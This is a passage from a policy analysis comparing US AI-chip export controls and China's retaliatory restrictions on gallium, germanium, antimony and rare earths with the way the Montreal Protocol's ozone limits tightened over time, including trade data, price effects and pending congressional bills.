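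None of these metals is scarce in the ground. Most gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium a tonne, so with perfect recovery, the 19,000 kilograms the United States uses each year would take 380,000 tonnes of bauxite, a fraction of what a large alumina refinery processes. Real plants recover much less, but the shortage is of recovery equipment, which few companies outside China have found worth running at Chinese prices.

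Gallium is a by-product of alumina refining and makes up a tiny part of a refinery's income. A higher gallium price therefore won't lead a refinery to process more bauxite. In a crisis, extra supply has to come from fitting recovery equipment to more refineries, which takes time.

### Answering controls with controls

China's early restrictions came soon after American ones, sometimes within days. Wachtmeister lists the main steps:

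| American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium, from 1 August |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip controls | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite |
| 2 December 2024: controls on HBM and more tools | 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
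| 2 April 2025: new tariffs on nearly every country | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |

Wachtmeister treats the restrictions of 2023 and 2024 mainly as a response to technology controls, and those of 2025 mainly as a weapon in the tariff war. The rare-earth licences, which caused the most alarm abroad, were a response to tariffs, so they are weaker evidence of how China would respond to chip controls alone.

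China announced much wider export controls on 9 October 2025. They covered five more rare earths, equipment for processing rare earths, and some lithium batteries and graphite materials. They also required a Chinese licence for some goods made entirely outside China that contained even small amounts of controlled Chinese material. This requirement closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Ministry said it would decide case by case on exports for making the most advanced chips, so Beijing could in principle have influenced production at TSMC.

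President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff the next day. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a one-year truce. The United States reduced some tariffs, and in November China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

### What China suspended and what it kept

The truce left a good deal in place. This is how the main measures stood on 5 December 2026:

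| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, for all destinations | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users or purposes | In force |
| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

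Gallium is a dual-use good, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. During the truce, an American maker of phone chips can buy Chinese gallium if the seller gets a licence, but a maker of military radar can't. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, confirms that the military ban still applies. China has also eased rare-earth licensing somewhat. Johnston reports that it has begun to give selected exporters general licences, so they don't have to apply separately for each sale.

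The November 2026 rule on rented chips tested the truce. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, cites a Bloomberg report of an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

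Beijing could have carried out that threat simply by letting the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban end on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension on 24 November, but for two months rather than another year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing had already extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules by two months on 9 November, a week before Washington announced the chip rule. The short extensions therefore can't be only a reaction to the chip rule.

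China's suspension of its export ban on the metals now ends at roughly the same time as the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports her comments to Voice of America. A day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, so the January talks will cover much more than chips and metals.

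### What the restrictions did to prices and supplies

Wachtmeister found that prices in Europe rose by 365 per cent for gallium and 400 per cent for germanium, and that antimony rose by 437 per cent. These are small markets with few published trades, and other estimates are lower. Kumar and Kotasthane put the international wholesale price of high-purity germanium in January 2026 at 2.2 times its level three years earlier. Langford (2026), writing in the mining trade press, reports that antimony prices fell sharply in the first half of 2026 but remained well above their level in the previous decade.

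American supplies held up better than the prices suggest. The USGS summaries give these quantities, of which those for 2025 are estimates:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
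| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (kg) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Antimony oxide imports (tonnes) | 17,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |

The Chinese ban covered almost all of 2025, yet American imports of gallium metal more than doubled and imports of antimony oxide rose by over 60 per cent. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China raised American costs without reducing American use. They attribute the continued use to suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada, more wafer production in the United States, and leakage through third countries.

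Leakage probably helped the United States keep importing gallium. Japan and Russia, the only other countries that still produced primary gallium, together made about 9,000 kilograms in 2025, far less than the United States imported. The rest must have come from recycled scrap, foreign refiners' existing stocks, or Chinese metal that had passed through another country. China's order of December 2024 forbade resale to the United States, but Chinese officials, like American ones, have difficulty tracking goods after the first sale.

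The case is weaker for germanium. Kumar and Kotasthane think American consumption of germanium also held up, but they infer this from imports, stockpiles and recycling because nobody has published consumption figures for recent years. Combined imports of metal and dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, also gives an innocent explanation for the rise in dioxide imports, that buyers stocked up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods. China's exports of germanium metal to all countries fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025.

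The rare-earth licences stopped factories. China's magnet exports to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month because it was short of magnets, and in June the European association of car-parts makers said that several production lines and plants had shut. Carmakers can't sell a car without the few small magnets in parts such as the window motors and power steering.

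Exports recovered unevenly after the two governments reached agreements on licensing. The United States received 512 tonnes of magnets in August 2026, 13 per cent less than a year before, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The research firm Capital Economics suspected that China was slowing approvals to test the limits of the truce. China was not short of magnets to sell, since its total magnet exports had just reached a record for the first half of a year, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026).

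China has treated Japan more harshly since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's comments on Taiwan. Chinese magnet exports to Japan in August 2026 were 17 per cent lower than a year earlier, and exports of unwrought tungsten were down by 95 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). The dispute wasn't about chips, but Japan's toolmakers are essential to the chip controls, and its government now knows that displeasing Beijing can reduce Japan's supply of these materials.

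### Modelling a complete cut-off

In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), the USGS estimated what would happen if China stopped all exports of both metals. The model first estimates how much metal would remain available, allowing for stocks, spare capacity elsewhere and how buyers and sellers would respond to higher prices. It then finds the pattern of output across about 400 American industries that is closest to normal without using more metal than is available.

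Most industries that use gallium need it for only some of their products. In the model, if a tenth of an industry's output contains gallium, that tenth shrinks first, and any further fall comes from lost orders between industries. Earlier models exaggerated the damage because they counted the industry's whole output as dependent on the metal.

The central estimate is a loss of $3.4 billion in American GDP, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium accounts for nearly all of it. The loss is far larger than the $15 million the United States spent on gallium metal imports in 2025, but only about 0.01 per cent of the American economy.

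China's actual ban did not fairly test this estimate, because it applied to one country, while the model assumes a ban on all countries. The model also measures lost output in dollars, so a missing radar component and a missing LED of the same price count equally, even though the radar component would matter more to the Pentagon.

### How much leverage does this give Beijing?

China's threat to withhold gallium is easier to believe because carrying it out would cost China very little. If the United States bought no Chinese gallium, exporters would lose perhaps a thousandth as much as Nvidia could lose in Chinese sales under American controls.

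The invented contest from earlier in this comparison shows how the threat of even limited retaliation can change a policy that is only slightly better than the alternative. Suppose that chip sales to China earn the United States 5 points. It then scores −5 if it sells and −4 if it imposes a leaky ban, so it prefers the ban. If China responds to the ban by withholding minerals, which takes another 2 points from the United States, the ban leaves it at −6 and selling becomes the better choice.

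The events of 2025 partly fit this. Washington and Beijing agreed on 27 June to speed up rare-earth licences, and on 3 July the United States lifted a five-week-old ban on selling chip-design software to China. Wachtmeister concludes that the mineral controls did much to shape the course and outcome of the conflict. But the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs of more than 100 per cent, which both had reasons to lower. The American concessions on chips themselves also had other causes, including Nvidia's lobbying and the money from sales.

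The November 2026 rule is evidence that China's leverage is not very strong. The United States issued it when China could have restored its ban within days, and China did not. But the rule still lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, and American officials may have left that option open partly to avoid a harsher response. Public evidence does not settle how strong China's leverage is.

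CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* treats the threat as serious, describing the 2023 licences on gallium as a warning shot and arguing that China has been "tightening the screws" since. Kumar and Kotasthane argue, in effect, that China has already acted on the threat and done little damage. Both can be right about different materials. Gallium is compact, and American industry needs only about 2 per cent of China's output, so even a little leakage can meet much of that need. Magnet shortages are harder to work around because magnets are shaped for particular motors, and a carmaker short of one kind can't easily use another.

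### How soon could others replace Chinese supply?

Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish between countries that dominate a product because they make it cheaply and those that dominate because no one else knows how to make it. They put China's gallium and germanium in the first category and advanced lithography machines in the second. If prices stay high, other countries can resume producing gallium, which Germany and Kazakhstan made until the 2010s, but high prices alone won't enable a country to build an EUV lithography machine.

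The idle capacity may already exist for gallium. Schnebele estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times American consumption, though it is unclear how much of the equipment would still run. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. But China has far more idle capacity, about 700,000 kilograms a year, and could flood the market as soon as the new projects opened. Investors will probably want a guaranteed minimum price or a government as a partner.

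A company also began mining antimony in Montana in 2025, and another broke ground on a mine in Idaho that October with a conditional award of $80 million from the Pentagon.

Rare earths will take longer, and refining them is harder than mining them. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes in 2025, an eighth of the world total. But *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) found no American company producing the heavier ones, such as dysprosium, at a sustained commercial scale, though at least five were building the capacity. The Pentagon has lent $150 million for a separation plant at Mountain Pass in California, and another American agency approved $465 million for a mine in Brazil. China has also banned exports of the technology for separating rare earths and making magnets from them, so newcomers have to develop much of it themselves. Analysts cited by MiningMX think Western supply chains are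 still years away.

China's leverage will probably weaken first in gallium and antimony and last in heavy rare earths and magnets. Using that leverage weakens it faster, just as denying chips to China has strengthened demand for Huawei's chips.

### Does mutual dependence steady the controls?

On one reading, each side now has enough to lose that it will behave carefully. China wants chips and tools, the United States wants magnets, and neither gains from a complete break. The extension of 24 November supports this view, because Beijing continued to allow civilian sales of gallium and germanium despite its public anger over the chip rule. If so, American controls could settle near their present level, with small adjustments that both governments can tolerate.

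The other reading is that US dependence on Chinese magnets makes the chip controls something to trade. If Washington will relax a chip rule in return for magnets, Beijing has a reason to slow magnet exports whenever it wants a rule relaxed. Washington lifted the 2025 software ban after only five weeks as part of such an exchange. Companies can't plan around controls that might change at the next summit, and allies may hesitate to give up sales to China for a rule that Washington could bargain away.

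The second reading fits the evidence since 2025 somewhat better, mainly because two governments in a stable balance would be unlikely to need to renew it every two months. A stable balance could still emerge if the January talks produce a longer agreement, and it becomes less dependent on Beijing's goodwill as other countries learn to make magnets.

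## Do the controls tighten over time and stay in place?

The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs became stricter twice within five years, and members have never reversed them. The American chip controls have also spread to more products, countries and uses. But the limit on how powerful a chip Chinese companies may buy has gone down twice and up twice since 2022.

### How the treaty tightens

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from its expert panels. Members can then change the treaty in two ways.

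An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as later amended, sets out the procedure. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, where members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision doesn't need ratification by national parliaments. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

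A proposal needs two-thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal backed by all the developing countries and 15 of the others has 125 votes, more than the 100 it needs, but fails because at least 21 of the 40 must agree. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the members' total consumption, which let the United States and the European Community together block any change. An amendment text published by UNEP shows that the double majority replaced this test. Members have so far agreed their adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule has mattered mainly as an incentive to reach agreement. A country that dislikes an adjustment can't opt out of it, and can leave the treaty only with a year's notice.

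An amendment adds new chemicals or duties and binds only the countries that ratify it, so it takes longer than an adjustment to come into force. The London meeting of 1990 agreed on both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment had to wait until August 1992 for enough ratifications.

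Even the first cut was hard to stop, because the original *Montreal Protocol* text halved CFC consumption automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting decided otherwise. Later adjustments tightened the schedule. The table shows the share of its 1986 consumption that a rich country was allowed under each version.

| Year | 1987 treaty | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
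| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second change came after NASA reported high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the northern hemisphere in early 1992. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. That November, the other members agreed to the same deadline.

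The treaty has five amendments, which UNEP's *Amendments* lists with their dates:

| Amendment | Main additions |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | More CFCs and two chlorine solvents; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, methyl bromide and a group of bromine compounds |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane; limits on producing HCFCs |
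| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs |

The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and now covers about 100 that deplete ozone, plus 18 HFCs, according to Meg Seki of the Ozone Secretariat in Mongabay's *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021).

*Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018), an account by Seki's predecessor, reports that the HFC amendment took six years of discussion and another year of formal negotiation. The amendment sets cuts decades ahead. Most rich countries had to make a 10 per cent cut in 2019 and must reach 85 per cent by 2036, while the last developing countries have until 2047. The limits will tighten on those dates even if members hold no further meetings.

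The treaty has also survived changes of government in the United States, which pushed hardest for it. The first Trump administration didn't send the HFC amendment to the Senate, but in December 2020 President Trump signed a law that ordered similar cuts. American chemical companies with substitutes to sell had supported those cuts. The United States ratified the amendment in October 2022, the same month BIS issued its first AI chip controls.

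### Twelve American decisions

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | BIS, under President Biden | Military use, weapons design and surveillance |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider limits that catch the A800 and H800; more countries | BIS | Chips just outside the old limits were nearly as good for training |
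| 2 December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools | BIS | China's production of advanced chips for military use |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS, a week before Biden left office | Diversion, and keeping the most advanced AI in trusted countries |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Trump administration, by notice to Nvidia | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| 13 May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | BIS | Burdens on companies and damage to relations with other countries |
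| July–August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15 per cent of revenue | President Trump | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
| 29 September 2025 | Ownership rule for listed firms | BIS | Listed firms' use of subsidiaries |
| 10 November 2025 | One-year suspension of the ownership rule | BIS, after Trump met President Xi | The trade truce |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share | President Trump | American jobs and manufacturing |
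| 13 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | BIS | American technological superiority |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies; formal end of the Diffusion Rule | Treasury and the National Security Council | Chinese access through data centres abroad |

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expansion in the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The trend holds for what the rules cover. The first rules dealt with chips and chipmaking tools bound for China, and later ones added memory, dozens of other destinations, Chinese subsidiaries abroad and rented computing power.

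The trend is much less clear for the chips themselves. This table shows the most powerful Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could legally import in each period, with its total processing performance (TPP).

| Period | Chip | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | H800 | 15,800 |
| November 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,370 |
| April to July 2025 | Only weaker chips | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,370 |
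| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 |

By this measure the limit is back where it was in 2023, though this somewhat overstates the retreat, because a fixed limit gets tighter as better chips come out. The H800 had the same TPP as Nvidia's best chip at the time, whereas the H200 has two-fifths of the TPP of the B200, a chip from 2024. Chinese buyers also need a licence for the H200, which they didn't need for the H800.

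### The H20 and H200 decisions

The H20 licence requirement cost Nvidia $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it had made for China and could no longer sell there. Three months later, soon after a meeting between Trump and Jensen Huang, the company said the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and also described the chips as part of the deal that had restarted Chinese magnet exports. Neither explanation addressed the risk the government had cited in April, that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers.

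Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. The arrangement's legal basis was weak, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also involved little money in the end. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, when Beijing was discouraging purchases, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, which would make the government's 15 per cent share about $7.5 million.

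The government found a better legal form for its 25 per cent charge on the H200. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the January 2026 rule requires a laboratory to test them in the United States before they go on to China. The government can therefore collect the charge as a tariff, a tax on imports, when the chips enter the United States.

Sales started slowly. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026, more than eight months after Trump's announcement, but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the third quarter of its financial year (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, equivalent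 to less than 2 per cent of the computing power the Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026. The tariff on these sales could have brought the government up to $600 million.

Those sales have now stopped. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast to investors (Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026)). Her statement about shipments is much stronger evidence than the forecast, because Nvidia's previous forecast had also assumed no such revenue. The government hadn't withdrawn its approval, so this tightening came from the company. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that national security was changing the company's market, which suggests that Nvidia stopped out of political caution, though Chinese buyers'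 own difficulties in getting permission may have contributed.

### The ownership rule

A company on the Entity List could get round its listing by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. The September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. If one listed firm held 30 per cent of a supplier and another held 20, the rule covered the supplier and any company the supplier half owned. Exporters had to check who owned a customer as well as whether its name was on the list.

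China responded ten days later with its October 2025 export controls, and under the truce that followed, the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the two governments extended the truce in September 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS had presented the rule as a way to close a loophole in existing controls. That loophole had not shrunk by the time the United States suspended the rule, but closing it now risked Chinese export controls in return.

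### The turn in November 2026

In mid-November Huang resigned over reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. Kate Koren, the former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had raised doubts about Huang's case for selling to China and that tighter controls were becoming more likely.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the administration's disagreement public when he said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Three days later, the department issued the rule on rented chips and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, AsiaOne reports. The agency responsible for export controls was thus publicly distancing itself from the most important one of the year. Megaspeed went on the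 Entity List a week later.

Trump did not settle the argument between the two camps, saying "They both are acceptable but they are different views", and added that he had no plans to replace Lutnick. On 22 November he called for Huang's return. Nvidia announced the next day that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, after senior officials told the board that his return posed no national security risk. Trump agreed, but told the company to continue its internal investigation into whether it had obeyed the export controls (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

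The people who favoured sales and those who opposed them are therefore still in place. Mollman and Feldman report that Congress has become more hostile to those who favoured sales, and that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Why the policy swings

American law leaves nearly all of these choices to the executive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president decide which goods need a licence and how officials should judge applications. BIS usually puts its rules into force at once and takes comments afterwards. It can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by writing to a company, as it did for the H20. And it can leave a rule on the books without enforcing it. The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for 18 months after BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce it, and Reuters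 says the delay in replacing it let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

This much discretion makes the controls easy to bargain over. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the focus of trade tension had moved from tariffs to export controls on both sides. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Each meeting is an occasion to offer or threaten a change. This can also work in favour of controls, as with the November rule, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

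Discretion also encourages lobbying, because a company has to persuade only a few people. In 2025 senators tried to amend the annual defence bill to include the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal with White House support, and Congress dropped it. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, Faisal reports. In his written testimony that day, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that America should always get the most advanced chips first. The GAIN AI Act had the same aim, though Nvidia could share that aim and still oppose a law enforcing it.

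The ozone treaty also faced lobbying and trade disputes, but panels of experts from many countries published their findings before its members voted. A government that wanted to delay a phase-out had to respond to a public report on whether substitutes existed. For chip controls, BIS explains each rule when it issues it, but nobody regularly publishes an assessment of how many chips China has, what its laboratories have done with them and what the last rule changed. When the US government called the H20 a risk in April 2025 and then allowed a chip with nearly seven times its TPP the following January, it did not have to explain the difference using a shared body of evidence.

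Such a panel would be harder to set up for chips. Ozone experts could ask manufacturers in every country, but some of the best evidence about Chinese computing power is secret, and China has no reason to supply more. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could still assess the available evidence together, so that they would at least be arguing from the same numbers.

### Is flexibility useful?

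Speed is the best argument for leaving the controls to officials. BIS brought the A800 and H800 under control about a year after its first rule, without waiting for Congress. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and 19 months later it still wasn't law. A threshold set in statute would also become outdated quickly, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold a year.

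Discretion also lets a government correct its mistakes and make bargains. The Diffusion Rule annoyed allies, and BIS could drop it within months. Relaxing the H20 controls may have helped restart magnet supplies that American factories needed, and a president who couldn't relax controls would have had less to offer. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, makes a more commercial argument, urging Congress to leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

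Chatham House thinks the changes have produced "the worst of both worlds", because companies and governments in the supply chain can't plan around a contradictory policy. Chinese companies can adapt more easily. They buy as many chips as they can whenever the rules loosen, and support domestic suppliers in case the rules tighten again.

The ozone regime was also flexible, but mostly toward stricter controls. Members could vote to bring a deadline forward, and any country could go further than the treaty required. In the United States, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set a phase-out schedule and required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed it up if the treaty became stricter or substitutes arrived sooner. The agency had no similar power to slow it down. Congress could likewise set a minimum level of chip controls in law and let BIS add to them. BIS could still act quickly, but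 the president would lose bargaining power.

### Bills to fix the controls in law

Congress is now trying to limit the president's discretion over chip sales. Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would do this most directly, and he got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were moving to include three export-control measures in all, to Beijing's displeasure.

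| Bill | What it would fix in law | What it would leave to officials |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other licences | Whether to license weaker chips such as the H200 |
| Chip Security Act | Checks on where exported chips are | Which method to use |
| MATCH Act | Limits on chipmaking tools, after 150 days for allies to match them | Whether to let companies such as ASML service restricted tools in China |

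Faisal reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which originally banned that servicing outright. The AI OVERWATCH Act also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centres abroad.

None of the three measures was law on 5 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to put them all in the defence bill, but both chambers still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes *Politico* as calling Scott's support a significant endorsement. The measures have support in both parties, including from Elizabeth Warren, so they depend less than most on who controls Congress.

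The Blackwell ban would be the first fixed limit on chip sales that a president couldn't lift alone, but it could be brief. If it took effect in January 2027 and Congress didn't renew it, it would end in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips will be about four years old. The 30-day review may also be weaker than it sounds. Congress has a similar power to block arms sales by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way.
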